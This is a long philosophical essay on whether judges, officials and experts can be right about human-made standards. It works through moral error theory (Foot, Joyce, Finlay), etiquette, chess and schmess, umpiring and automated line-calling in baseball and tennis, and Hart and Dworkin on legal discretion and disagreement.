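In 1972 Foot also saw no grounds for believing in the third kind, and she doubted that the idea even made sense. So she and Joyce agree about what reasons there are but disagree about what moral claims mean. Joyce thinks moral claims are of the third kind, so "he should repay the loan" is untrue. Foot thought the claim could be true, as the secretary's was, and that philosophers were mistaken in what they added to it. For Joyce to be right, the idea of extra authority must make enough sense for people to mean it when they talk about right and wrong, whereas Foot thought it might be only a feeling that we mistake for a thought.

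Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, argues against Joyce that even if everyone assumes that morality has absolute authority, the assumption need not be part of what "wrong" means. For centuries almost everyone wrongly assumed that water was an element, but people who said that there was water in the well were still telling the truth. Joyce thinks that morality is a special case, because people have always known of the view that values are relative and have mostly rejected it for morals. They readily gave up the idea of absolute motion, by contrast, because they had never thought much about the alternative. Finlay replies that many thoughtful people, and a great many undergraduates, have accepted some form of relativism. He adds that we should be wary of what people say on this subject, since someone who wants to influence others has a motive for talking as if his values had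 absolute authority.

Joyce's best example is a judge at the Nuremberg trials who begins his condemnation of the Nazis with "According to our standards". Everyone would feel that the judge had said far too little. Finlay agrees, and his explanation is that when we leave a standard unstated, we demand that our hearers respect it, and a judge who states it drops that demand. Finlay also denies that the judge has to refer to himself or his side. On his view, what the Nazis did was wrong in relation to the end of promoting human wellbeing, for example, whatever standards they or anyone else accepted.

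This deals well with the wording of the judgment, but a defendant could still ask why he should care about human wellbeing. Finlay's judge can give no reason to a man who cares nothing for it. Joyce thinks that people who condemn the Nazis mean that even such a man has a reason. Finlay grants that some people at Nuremberg may have wanted there to be one, and that some moral claims may be mistaken as a result. But he points out that error theory is true only if *all* basic moral claims are untrue, and he thinks we should also look at cases where less is at stake. He admits that he has not proved his own account of what moral claims mean.

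Perhaps this matters less than either side supposes. A reviewer of Joyce's book observes that once chemists had a better explanation of burning, nothing about phlogiston was worth keeping. But someone who stops believing that everyone has a reason to be moral may still care about fairness, decency and respect. She would live much as Foot's volunteers do, whether or not she still called her judgments true.

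Jaquet raises a different worry about the comparison with etiquette. Your reason not to speak with your mouth full depends on your taking part in some institution, but your reason not to set a cat on fire doesn't seem to. If a village dropped its rule against burning cats, the cats would suffer just as much. Finlay's account can handle this, because it ties "wrong" to ends as well as to the rules of institutions. Burning a cat is wrong in relation to the end of preventing suffering, and no change of custom affects that. But on this reading the moral judge needs to know about cats and pain, and knowing what the villagers expect could mislead her.

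### Foot changes her mind

Foot changed her mind about reasons more than once. In 1958 she thought it necessary to show that virtue benefits the person who has it. She withdrew that in the 1972 article, and in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she gave up the 1972 view as well. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve interviewed her in 2002, and in his *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009) she calls the 1972 article "notorious" and says she had been "brash enough" to claim that reasons depend on desires.

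Foot credits the change to her friend Warren Quinn, who asked why practical rationality should matter so much if a person could act despicably and still be rational. Philosophers had usually started with an account of rationality, such as getting as much as possible of what one wants, and then tried to show that acting morally is rational on that account. Quinn's question suggested to her that an account of rationality should instead be judged by whether it fits with morality.

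Foot tries this out on Voorhoeve with the case of a young smoker who says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Most of us would call him silly, which implies that he has a reason to do something he doesn't care about. Foot thinks it will be hard to explain why his own future health gives him such a reason but the good of other people does not. Voorhoeve objects that prudence has some connection with a person's own present or future projects, while the pursuit of goodness may have none.

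Foot answers that human beings need both prudence and justice. She compares moral goodness with the goodness of plants and animals. Owls need good night vision, so an owl without it is defective. A peacock needs the colour in its tail to get a mate, but as far as Foot knows, the blue patch on a blue tit has no such role, so a blue tit without it would only be unusual. In the same way, human beings need courage to face danger and loss, and justice to live together, and someone who lacks these has a defect, which for Foot includes a defect in recognising reasons. She doesn't much like the word "moral" for these judgments, because it suggests concern for other people, and failing to look after oneself is equally a defect of the will. In *Error Theory and the Concept of Morality*, Bloomfield similarly complains that Joyce's error theory assumes a modern and peculiarly social conception of morality.

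Foot's later view keeps some of her 1972 article. When Voorhoeve reminds her of the "cool calculating man" in her earlier work, who cares nothing for morality and never will, she grants that "irrational" may not be the right word for him. She says instead that he fails to recognise and act on something that is a reason. She also didn't need to take back what she had said about the invitation and the club secretary. Those examples showed only that the way we use "should" doesn't prove that moral rules have special authority, and in *Natural Goodness* she looks for that authority in human needs.

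An error theorist will not find Foot's later view convincing. He can agree that human beings need justice as owls need night vision, and still ask why a particular person has a reason to be a good example of his species. Foot would reply that if practical rationality includes recognising moral reasons, he is asking why one should do what it is rational to do, and that the giving of reasons has to stop somewhere. This answers him only if he already accepts her account of rationality. Anyone who does accept it should also accept that there are reasons to be moral that don't depend on desires, and that Joyce's argument for error theory therefore fails.

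### Playing along

People often say that etiquette tells them to put the fork on the left but that they don't *really* have to. Wodak (2018), in *Mere formalities*, tries to explain this distinction. Most philosophers, he says, start with rules in general and ask what must be added to give them authority. Wodak thinks we need to understand real authority first, just as we need to know what a duck is to understand what a fake duck is. On his view, when we take etiquette to be a mere formality, we treat its rules as we treat a story. Sherlock Holmes is a detective in the stories but not a real one. Similarly, etiquette may require someone to reply to an invitation in the third person, but that rule alone doesn't mean they really have to.

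He illustrates this with children who pretend that tree stumps are bears. They agree that they must capture the bears, and they run about with ropes trying to do so. If asked, they will say that they have to capture the bears but don't really have to. They accept and act on "we must capture the bears" without believing it. Wodak thinks that many of us accept the rules of table manners in this way. An expert on etiquette would then be like an expert on the Holmes stories. She can be right where others are wrong, and she can speak from the point of view of etiquette without sharing it, much as the legal philosopher Joseph Raz thinks lawyers can make "detached statements" about the law.

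An obvious objection is that following etiquette doesn't feel like pretending. Wodak replies that we rarely step outside etiquette, whereas a play ends. He adds that we believe some of the things we accept, as readers of a historical novel do when the siege in the story really took place. There may be a good reason to reply to an invitation in the third person, because people use good manners to show respect, a point Wodak takes from Sarah Buss and Cheshire Calhoun.

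The argument from respect is the best reason for thinking that manners are more than convention. Convention determines which reply is polite, just as it determines that "thanks" expresses gratitude. But once the convention exists, Mr Hall may reasonably feel slighted if Dr Rao ignores it, and if she has a reason not to slight him, she has a reason to write the proper reply. The water glass is a weaker case, as few hosts would feel insulted by it. The argument also has to allow for manners that express contempt. Wodak mentions the racist etiquette of the American South under slavery and segregation, and he thinks it implausible that such rules give anyone even a weak reason to follow them.

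Wodak also describes a pimp called Kevin, who beat a woman called Lois with a pool cue. Kevin knew that this was immoral, but the rules of his trade required him to punish disobedience. Wodak argues that if all standards are on a par, we can't explain how Kevin went wrong in putting the pimps' rules first. We can only say that he kept one code and broke another. Wodak's solution is that real reasons automatically beat fictional ones, just as a real turkey is more use at Thanksgiving than a drawing of a one-ton turkey. He does not try to show that moral reasons are real. Error theorists deny that they are, so they can't explain Kevin's mistake this way. They could still say, as Foot did in 1972, that a person's own concerns give him reasons. According to Wodak, Kevin had much respect and affection for Lois, so he may have had a reason not to hurt her that didn't depend on either code. But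 this wouldn't explain the mistake of a man who did the same thing and felt nothing for her.

### Four answers for etiquette

A group's customs determine the right answer to a question of etiquette, so facts about etiquette depend on convention. Whether a particular breach is rude may also depend on how people respond to it, as with the reply to old friends.

A group of people could all be wrong about etiquette on a particular occasion. Everyone at a table might misremember where the water glass goes. But if everyone in the country puts it on the right for long enough, that is where it goes. Etiquette leaves less room for shared error than chess does, because chess has written rules that all the players could misapply, and etiquette has little of that kind to check people against. A whole table could still be wrong about who the guest of honour is, or fail to notice that a visitor is offended.

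**We can tell a better judge from a worse one by whose predictions come true.** If one friend says that the Halls will be hurt by an informal reply and another says that they won't notice, Mr Hall's reaction on Saturday may show who was right. The judge needs to predict what people expect, which may differ from what they privately think, because a host can find a rule silly and still mind when a guest breaks it. We could test a language model or a waiter in the same way, by asking how appropriate people would find an act and comparing the answer with what people say. This would test knowledge of common rules better than skill in reading an occasion, because a written question leaves out much of what a guest in the room can see.

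**Does the answer bind someone who rejects the practice?** It does in Foot's sense: the rule still applies to him, and the secretary need not apologise for stating it. But the rule has only formal normativity, so he may have no reason to comply if he cares nothing for the club or the people in it. Dr Rao could despise etiquette and still have a reason to answer the Halls properly, if she did not want to hurt their feelings.

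## How do games make some judgments better than others?

Games usually have more definite standards than etiquette, so it is easier in a game to show that one judge is better than another. Friends who disagree about whether the Halls will mind an informal reply have to wait until Saturday and then interpret Mr Hall's expression, while chess players who disagree about a move can set up the position and play it out.

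Games involve more than one kind of judgment. In chess, moving a bishop straight along a row is illegal, because bishops move only diagonally. If a player makes a legal bishop move that loses his queen, the move is bad. A player in a hopeless position with an hour left on his clock might let the hour run down, hoping his opponent will get bored and make a mistake. This is legal and might even work, but most players would call it unsporting. People also call some moves beautiful and others ugly. Being good at one of these kinds of judgment doesn't guarantee being good at the others, so an arbiter who knows the rule book by heart can play badly, and a grandmaster can be a bad sport.

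### Rules that create a game

The philosopher John Searle called rules like those of chess "constitutive" because they create the activity they govern. Without them, nobody could give checkmate, and a player moving her rook would only be pushing a piece of wood across a board. The rules of etiquette, by contrast, mostly regulate things that people would do anyway, such as eating dinner.

*A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* (Lenta and Beck, 2006) points out that complex games have several types of rules. Some forbid certain conduct, some give powers to officials, and some specify what a player must do to win. The rules about winning give the game an aim, which makes it possible to check whether a move is good. In chess, a player can force a win if she has a move that gives checkmate, or a move after which she can still force a win whatever her opponent replies. So in any position, either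 one player can force a win or both can avoid losing. The rules determine which, even if nobody has worked it out, as is the case for the starting position.

Etiquette has no aim that everyone agrees on. Dr Rao might be trying to please the Halls, to impress the other guests or just to get through the evening, and the best reply to the invitation could depend on which.

### Two positions

Chess players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row, counting rows from White's side. Suppose White has a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a queen on e2, and a rook behind the queen on e1. Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, a rook on d8, a queen on b6, and a knight on a5. It is White's turn. Black has an extra knight, so a beginner who counts the pieces will think Black is winning.

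White moves her queen to e8, where it attacks the king but can be taken by Black's rook. The king can't move, because his own pawns are in front of him and the queen attacks the squares on both sides. None of Black's pieces can get between the queen and the king, so his only legal move is to take the queen with his rook. White's rook then takes that rook and attacks the king along the same row. Black can't capture this rook, and the game is over.

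If the beginner thought that giving away the queen was a terrible move, he was wrong, and White could prove it to him in two moves.

Strong players also disagree about moves, and some of their disagreements are harder to settle. In the Ruy Lopez, an old chess opening, White's bishop attacks a knight and Black often attacks the bishop with a pawn. White can retreat the bishop, as most grandmasters do, or take the knight. If she takes, Black usually recaptures and ends up with two pawns on the same column. These pawns are a weakness if most other pieces come off the board, but Black has kept both his bishops, which are powerful when the board is open. Emanuel Lasker took the knight against José Raúl Capablanca in 1914 and won, and Bobby Fischer took up the same line in the 1960s.

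Both moves probably preserve the draw, though nobody has proved this. If they do, neither is better against a perfect opponent, but one can still be a better choice for a particular player. Someone who plays endings badly, for example, has little use for an advantage that appears in the ending. A player who prefers one line because its games are more elegant isn't predicting better results, so losing with it won't show that she is wrong. But if someone proved that one of the moves loses by force, the players would have been disagreeing about more than style.

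### Why chess programs can outplay every human judge

The rules of chess make it possible to train a machine to judge moves without having it imitate grandmasters, whose mistakes it would also learn. A program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one, regardless of anyone's opinion. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned this way, starting with only the rules, and beat one of the strongest programs of its day. Programs can also look ahead through far more positions than a person can, as Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

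A chess program can become a better judge of moves than the people who built it, and they can find out that it has. If a grandmaster thinks a program's move is bad, he can test it by playing against the program from that position, though nowadays he will almost certainly lose.

Self-play wouldn't teach a program whether the man who lets his clock run down is unsporting, because the rules for winning don't cover sportsmanship. We could train a program to predict whether players would call him unsporting, but we would have to check its answers against what players think.

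### Final but not infallible

Chess players rarely need an official to tell them who has won. In faster sports, an official has to rule at once, and the players have to accept the ruling. This can make it seem that officials aren't judging anything and that the score is whatever the scorer says it is.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a game in *The Concept of Law* (1961) to challenge the view that the law is whatever courts say it is. Suppose players who have been applying a scoring rule themselves appoint a scorer and agree to treat his rulings as final. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer's job is to apply it. If he misses a goal, the official score leaves it out, but he has still made a mistake, and the players can say so.

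Hart contrasts ordinary games with one he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game no ruling could be a mistake, so no scorer could be better than another at getting the score right. Hart thought a game could survive occasional errors by its officials. But if a scorer kept ignoring the scoring rule and the players went along with him, they would no longer be playing the same game.

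Part of the confusion comes from the word "discretion", which Ronald Dworkin, one of Hart's best-known critics, divided into three senses. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) explains, an official may have discretion because applying a standard takes judgment, because no other official can overrule him, or because the relevant authority has given him no standard to apply. In one of Dworkin's examples, a boxing referee has to award a round to the more aggressive fighter. That takes judgment, and perhaps nobody can overrule him, but he can still apply the standard well or badly. Only an official with no standard to apply resembles the scorer in scorer's discretion.

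### A cricket umpire's dilemma

Even a good official with clear rules can run into difficulty. Lenta and Beck discuss a cricket case that the philosopher Colin Radford devised in 1985. A batsman is out "Caught" if a fielder catches the ball after it comes off the bat and before it touches the ground. He is out "Leg Before Wicket" (LBW) if his leg stops a ball that would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three posts behind him, provided the ball did not touch his bat first.

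In Radford's case, the ball hits the batsman's leg in front of the stumps and flies up to the wicketkeeper, who catches it. The umpire is certain about all this, but he can't tell whether the ball brushed the bat before it hit the leg. If it did, the batsman is out Caught, and if it didn't, he is out LBW. The laws give the batsman the benefit of any doubt, and the umpire has a doubt about each way of being out. He also has to specify how the batsman is out, and there is no verdict of "Caught-or-LBW". So it seems that he must say "Not out", even though he knows the batsman must be out.

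A camera or a microphone might help, but the dilemma returns whenever the equipment can't tell either.

The laws of cricket distinguish between being out and being *given* out, much as Hart distinguished between the score and the scorer's ruling. A batsman can be out "in fact", yet the umpire must give him not out if the fielding side forgot to appeal. This weakens the reply that nothing has gone wrong because, on Lenta and Beck's account, the laws make a batsman out only if the umpire is certain.

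Lenta and Beck consider several ways for the umpire to deal with the dilemma. He could follow the letter of the laws, which makes his decisions predictable to players, gives him less room for bias, and leaves changes to the laws to cricket's governing body. On a view modelled on Dworkin's, he should ask what the players accepted when they agreed to play cricket, given the character of the game as a whole. He might conclude that the laws contain an unwritten exception for a batsman who must be out one way or the other. A drawback, for Lenta and Beck, is that the umpire would have to announce a verdict unlike any in the laws, which elsewhere specify which way of being out takes precedence.

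On a view closer to Hart's, the laws clearly require "Not out". An umpire who finds this too unfair may still give the batsman out, but he will be breaking the laws and will probably have to lie about what he saw. Lenta and Beck expect both sides to agree that the batsman should go. The two sides disagree about whether the umpire who sends him off is applying the laws or breaking them, and legal philosophers disagree in the same way about judges.

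Here the umpire needs to know the wording of the laws and have some idea of what they are for, like the guest who has to combine two customs about empty plates. To tell whether a move is legal, chess players hardly ever need to know what the rules are for.

### Balls, strikes and a more exact rule

Machines have begun to do part of the umpire's job in baseball. When the batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls a "strike" if the ball passed through an imaginary zone above home plate and a "ball" if it didn't. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players challenge these calls using a camera system that tracks each pitch. According to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), the batter, pitcher or catcher challenges a call by tapping his cap or helmet within about two seconds, without help from anyone else, and a graphic then shows where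 the ball went. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the umpire's call.

KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that players made 10,557 challenges during the regular season and that the automated ball-strike system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so the 54% is not the umpires' overall error rate. In a spring 2025 trial, players challenged 2.6% of called pitches.

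The system also showed how well players judged pitches. Among catchers with at least 75 challenges, Philadelphia's J. T. Realmuto had the best success rate, at 81%. The Dodgers outfielder Andy Pages lost 14 of his 25 challenges in the regular season, and when he lost another in the playoffs his manager forbade him to make any more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026). But a team can judge pitches well and still play badly. Cincinnati gained the most runs from challenges and finished last in its division.

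Before a machine could judge strikes, the league had to decide exactly what a strike was. The rulebook describes the zone as a three-dimensional box, but the Athol Daily News reported in 2023 that the zone umpires called was more like an oval. The league tested a three-dimensional zone, which called strikes on pitches that only nicked an edge of the box. It also tested a flat zone at the front of the plate, which called strikes on slow curveballs that then landed in the dirt. According to the guide, nobody who watches baseball would agree with those calls.

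The league settled on a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and reaching from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Independent testers therefore had to measure the batters, who stood straight and without their cleats.

*Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), by the umpire-rating website Umpire Scorecards, says that before 2026 there was no agreed truth to measure calls against. The site used to count only near-certain errors. It now uses the league's rectangle and calls the new system "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". That seems to me only partly right, since everyone already knew that a pitch far over the batter's head was not a strike. For pitches near the edge, though, people had to use their judgment to choose a definition before the machine could use it to correct their judgment, so the cameras did not simply reveal which calls had been right all along.

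The new system has made errors too. In May 2026, Athletics batter Tyler Soderstrom challenged a strike because he thought the pitch was low. After hearing from the system's operator, the umpire announced that the call was confirmed, and the team lost a challenge. The replay showed that the pitch was 0.8 inches too low, according to ABC30's *Athletics get wrong end of ABS gaffe against Yankees*. The ruling stood, but the league's exact definition of a strike made it easier to prove that the pitch was a ball.

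### In or out

Tennis has gone further than baseball, and at most big tournaments an electronic system now makes every line call. Wimbledon introduced it in 2025. In a match there that year, Sonay Kartal hit a shot out against Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, who stopped playing when the system made no call. According to the BBC's *'Human error'*, someone had switched off the tracking on part of the court by mistake, and the system missed three calls in one game. The umpire ordered a replay of the point, and Kartal won it and then the game, although Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

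The tournament's rules required the umpire to make the call himself if the system failed, and to replay the point only if he couldn't tell whether the ball was in. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he had seen it out. If so, he could judge where the ball landed well enough, but he didn't trust himself to make the call when the system hadn't. Sky Sports reported that the organisers have since made it impossible for operators to switch off the tracking manually.

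On clay courts the ball leaves a mark, which players can compare with the electronic call. At the 2026 Madrid Open, Elena Rybakina asked the umpire to come down and look at a mark that she said proved her opponent's serve was out. The umpire refused to override the system, according to EssentiallySports' *US Open Introduces Crucial Change as Electronic Line-Calling Faces Scrutiny*. Marks can mislead because a ball may skid, so Rybakina may have been wrong. But her complaint makes sense only if a serve is out because of where the ball lands. A rule that the electronic call is final gives the system the authority of Hart's scorer, whose rulings were final but could be wrong. If "out" came to mean only that the system had called the ball out, the players would be playing scorer's discretion with a machine as the scorer.

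The French Open still uses human judges. Its director, Amélie Mauresmo, says the line-calling machine is not yet completely reliable, a claim that better measurements could support or refute. The Wall Street Journal's *Kick the Machine Off the Court* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that tennis is more thrilling when people make the calls. It concedes that they make mistakes, including one at that year's French Open that may have lost Casper Ruud a point in a tiebreak. This second argument is about what sort of game tennis should be, which a precise instrument can't settle.

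Baseball faced a similar choice. The league had tested a version in which machines called every pitch, and dropped it partly because players didn't want to lose "framing", in which a catcher receives a pitch so that it looks more like a strike. Framing misleads the umpire, so wanting to keep it makes no sense if only accuracy matters. The players valued something besides accuracy, and weren't mistaken about where the strike zone was.

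### Chess and schmess

Suppose another club plays schmess, which has the same board and legal moves as chess, except that the player who gets checkmated wins. In the position with the queen on e8, White's second move, taking the rook, wins at chess and loses at schmess. The best player of each game can judge this move correctly by that game's rules, but neither can tell us from her skill which game to play.

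The name "schmess" comes from Tristram McPherson, who used it in an argument about ethics that David Enoch has also pressed. Sepielli (2021) describes the argument and tries to answer it in *Quietism and Counter-Normativity*. Enoch imagines people who deliberate about "counter-reasons" much as we deliberate about reasons. They think it obvious that the pain an action will cause you counts in favour of doing it, and they criticise anyone who ignores this. McPherson imagines a standard on which you have a "schmeason" to do something to the extent that it will increase suffering. Someone could be an expert on schmeasons. If nothing outside our standard and theirs gives ours more authority, it is hard to say what these people are getting wrong.

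Chess players can ignore this argument because they don't think everyone ought to play chess. It matters to people who think both that moral judgment is skill within a standard and that there is a right standard.

Enoch's own answer is that counter-reasons do not exist. McPherson suggests that reasons have more authority because they involve a special normative property that schmeasons lack. Neither answer would help an error theorist, since both rely on the kind of fact she rejects.

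Sepielli defends quietism, the view that only ethically relevant considerations should affect which ethical views we accept. On this view, pain and equality are relevant, but a theory about the meaning of "reason" generally isn't. For "schmeason" to be a real rival to "reason", Sepielli argues, it must at least guide people's actions in the same way. If both concepts only guide action and have no descriptive content, we find out what we have schmeason to do by thinking about ethics, just as we do with reasons. We will conclude that we have schmeason to avoid hurting innocent people, and that the imagined community is wrong about its own concept. If "schmeason" has more descriptive content than "reason", the two can conflict, but Sepielli argues that reasons then have more authority. He admits that his answer would fail if both concepts had descriptive content in equal amounts, but he finds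 this very unlikely.

The reply is ingenious, but Sepielli himself says it is not neutral, since it relies on our ability to reach correct conclusions by thinking about ethics. An error theorist will not grant that we have this ability. The reply also can't be extended to games. Someone who doesn't accept that checkmating your opponent wins the game isn't using the concept of winning at chess, so that description is part of the concept, and chess and schmess really do conflict.

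The baseball league's tests illustrate a more modest answer. The league compared several sets of rules, each with its own correct calls, and chose between them without believing that one was the true baseball. It looked at what fans and players said they preferred, how long games took and whether the calls struck people as ridiculous. The results gave people who cared about those things a reason to adopt the challenge system, but gave no reason to someone who wanted, say, as many walks as possible. A chess club could similarly defend chess against schmess by pointing out that its members enjoy chess more. This doesn't show that one game has authority over people who want something else, but people who share an aim can still choose well or badly between games.

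### Four answers for games

The rules and aim of a game determine which moves are legal and which are good, given the state of play. Facts about goals and checkmates therefore depend on convention. But an official usually also has to judge facts that don't, such as where a ball landed. Judgments about beauty and sportsmanship have no such definite basis, and depend more on how players and spectators respond.

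All the players of a game can be wrong about whether a move is good. For more than a century, chess experts thought that a king and a knight could often hold out against a king and two bishops. In 1983 Ken Thompson used a computer to work backwards from the final positions, and found that the side with the bishops could nearly always win, though it might take as many as 66 moves. A player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so for some years the international chess federation allowed extra moves in this ending, before going back to fifty. The federation could change whether a 66-move win counted, but it couldn't change the fact that the experts had been wrong about what the bishops could do.

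We can often tell better judges from worse ones by their results. Someone who doesn't understand chess can see who wins most games, and replays can show which umpire miscalls the most pitches. Checking a chess move is easy in a forced mate, harder in an opening like the Ruy Lopez, where the consequences may appear forty moves later, and harder still when the disagreement is about elegance.

A game's standard for the best move doesn't bind someone who isn't playing, and it may not settle what a player should do either. A father playing chess with his six-year-old daughter may know that a queen sacrifice is the best move on the board. But if he would rather she enjoyed the game, he has a good reason to play something else.

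## Can a lawyer or judge be right about rules that people made?

The driver who rolled through the stop sign can't opt out of the law the way a chess player can quit a game. The law applies to him whether or not he ever agreed to it, and officials can fine him. But people made the rules of the road just as they made the rules of chess, and the lawyer riding with him was right about what one traffic rule required.

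If the driver asks her how she knows, she can say that a state statute allowed the county to put up the sign, and that the state's constitution allowed the legislature to pass the statute. If he then asks why the constitution counts, she will eventually have to say that judges, police officers and other officials there in fact treat it as the highest law.

Legal positivists hold that whether something is law depends on social facts, such as who enacted it and how courts treat it, and not on whether it is fair or wise. A positivist can think a statute is wicked and still have no doubt that it is law.

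### The rule of recognition

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart gave the best-known account of where the lawyer's explanation ends. It ends at the rule of recognition, the practice by which officials identify which rules count as law. In Britain, the rule is roughly that whatever the monarch enacts in Parliament is law. Judges seldom state this rule, but they show that they accept it by looking up Acts of Parliament when they decide cases. Hart thought it pointless to ask whether the rule of recognition is itself legally valid. He compared this to asking whether the metal bar in Paris that then defined the metre was the correct length.

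Habits of obedience are not enough to explain legal duty, because a robber can get people to obey too. If he orders a bank clerk to hand over the money, she may have no real choice, but nobody thinks she has a duty to do it. Hart explained the difference by arguing that officials treat the rules of their system as a shared standard, which they cite when they criticise one another. He called this attitude the internal point of view. He thought people could take it without morally approving of the rules, out of long-term self-interest, or because their predecessors did, or because they want to do as others do. A legal system could therefore work well even if every judge were a moral error theorist.

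On this account, a legal expert knows which sources of law the officials accept and what those sources contain, and can work out what they imply about a particular case. She easily meets Goldman's definition of an expert, because most people know little about these things.

### Vehicles in the park

Hart's most famous example is a rule that forbids people to take vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the clear applications the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks that Hart almost certainly took the idea from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case in which the Supreme Court held that a stolen aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal statute.

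Hart was arguing against the legal realists, some of whom thought that rules hardly constrain judges. He thought they had spent too much time on appeals. People rarely appeal when the answer is obvious, so the cases in the law reports are an unusual sample. As Schauer points out, the realist Karl Llewellyn knew this well. Llewellyn said that litigated cases are to ordinary disputes as homicidal mania is to normal life.

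Hart thinks rules have a penumbra because lawmakers are "men, not gods", as Dajović explains in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*. Lawmakers have two handicaps. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and therefore they haven't fully decided what they want. The people who wrote the park rule were thinking of cars and buses, and wanted peace and quiet. When a child arrives in a toy car with an electric motor, nobody has decided how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure, so the official who deals with the case has to decide.

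Lon Fuller, an American critic of positivism, doubted that even the core was clear. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Anyone would call the truck a vehicle, but it seems silly to say that the rule keeps it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. According to Dajović, Hart later came to think that an obvious or agreed purpose could settle a case that the words alone left open. This conceded only part of what Fuller wanted, which was for purpose to override even plain words.

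The dispute between Hart and Fuller matters less for the question of expertise than it may seem to. Whichever of them is right, a lawyer who knows both the wording of the park rule and the reason for it will judge more cases correctly than one who knows only the wording. Both also accepted that some cases are clear. A man who drives his car through the park to save five minutes breaks the rule on either view.

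In the penumbra, the lawyer may still know that courts in neighbouring cities have let bicycles in, that the council discussed noise but not safety, and that a judge will listen to an argument about noise but not one about the cyclist's appearance. She can predict what a judge is likely to say. But if Hart is right, she can't know whether the rule forbids bicycles, because there is no answer until someone decides.

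### Choosing without a right answer

Hart said that judges in the penumbra exercise discretion. If this meant that they could do as they please, law would become a version of scorer's discretion. A lecture he gave at Harvard in 1956, which went unpublished for more than half a century, helps to explain what he meant.

According to Dajović, Hart distinguished discretion from mere choice, as when someone at a party takes a martini because she prefers it to sherry, and from following a clear rule, as when someone stands for the national anthem. Discretion lies between these, and Hart thought the word was nearly a synonym for "practical wisdom". His example is a young hostess giving her first dinner party, who is deciding whether to put out the beautiful old silver knives. They would suit the white tablecloth and the good glasses, but they are heavy. No rule settles the choice, but she can weigh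 these considerations well or badly and give reasons for her decision.

If this is right, one judge can be better than another in the penumbra even though neither has found the right answer. She can notice more of the considerations that matter, treat like cases alike, and explain her reasoning so that other lawyers can follow it. It is harder to say what makes one weighing of the considerations better than another. The hostess can at least find out whether her guests enjoyed themselves. But a judge who lets the toy car in and a judge who keeps it out may both have done their work well, and later events may never show that either was wrong.

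Dworkin attacked Hart by arguing that positivists must think a judge in a hard case has discretion in the strong sense, like a sergeant whose lieutenant has told him to pick any five men he likes for a patrol. Shiner replies that the comparison depends on a chain of command. An appeal court in British Columbia works under its own earlier decisions, which come from judges of the same rank, so it is hard to find anyone in the lieutenant's position who has left it free to choose. But Shiner also thinks Hart invited the attack. Hart's talk of "gaps" in the law and of fields "left open" makes it sound as if the rules settle everything up to a certain line and nothing beyond it.

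### Disagreeing about what the law is

Dworkin makes a later and deeper objection in *Law's Empire* (1986). In 1882 Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather in New York because he was afraid the old man would change his will, which left Elmer most of the estate. Elmer went to prison, and his grandfather's daughters asked the courts to stop him inheriting. The will was properly made, and the statute on wills had no provision about murderers.

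In 1889 New York's highest court ruled against Elmer. Judge Earl, writing for the majority, argued that judges should read statutes in light of general principles of law, one of which is that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Judge Gray dissented. He thought the statute was clear, and that taking away the inheritance would add to Elmer's punishment without authority from the legislature.

The judges agreed about what Elmer had done and about what the statute said. They disagreed about how the words of a statute, the intentions behind it and the principles of earlier cases combine to make something law. Dworkin calls this theoretical disagreement, and he thinks positivism can't account for it. If the law is whatever officials agree in treating as law, then where they don't agree there is no law yet, and the judges in Elmer's case had nothing to be right about. But both judges claimed to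 be saying what the law already was.

Dworkin thinks they were right to argue this way. In his view, a judge in a hard case should look for the principles that best fit the community's past legal decisions and show those decisions in the best moral light, and the law is what follows from those principles. He thinks there is usually a right answer, although lawyers can't prove it to everyone's satisfaction.

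An error theorist who accepts this account must also accept that claims about the law in hard cases are untrue, for the same reason that moral claims are. On this account, what the statute means depends on which principles are morally best, and the error theorist holds that nothing is morally better than anything else. Anyone who wants to use legal skill as a model for moral judgment without moral facts therefore needs something closer to Hart's account.

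### Mistaken, or not candid

Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher at the University of Chicago, defended positivism against Dworkin in *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement* (2009). He offered two possible explanations of what judges like Earl and Gray are doing. The first is that they are not fully candid. They know, or half know, that the law gives no answer, and they argue about what the law should be as if they had found their preferred answer in existing law. The second is that they are sincere but wrongly believe that legal practice already contains a test that settles the question.

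Leiter also argued that such cases are rare. Lawyers agree about nearly every legal question, and clients settle most disputes without going to court. He thinks a theory of law should explain this agreement first, and that Hart's does so easily.

His second explanation is an error theory that follows the steps of Joyce's argument. The conceptual step is that Earl and Gray both presuppose a shared test for how to read the statute on wills. The substantive step is that officials had never agreed on one. So neither "Elmer may inherit" nor "Elmer may not inherit" was true as a claim about what the law already was.

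Unlike moral error theory, which applies to all moral claims, this error theory applies only to some legal claims. It doesn't deny that Elmer's grandfather needed witnesses for his will, or that poisoning him was a crime. The missing fact is also an ordinary one that people can supply. After the court ruled, later judges treated its decision as a precedent, and it became true in New York that a murderer can't inherit from his victim. If moral error theorists are right, moral claims need a kind of authority that no court or legislature could create, because it can't come from agreement.

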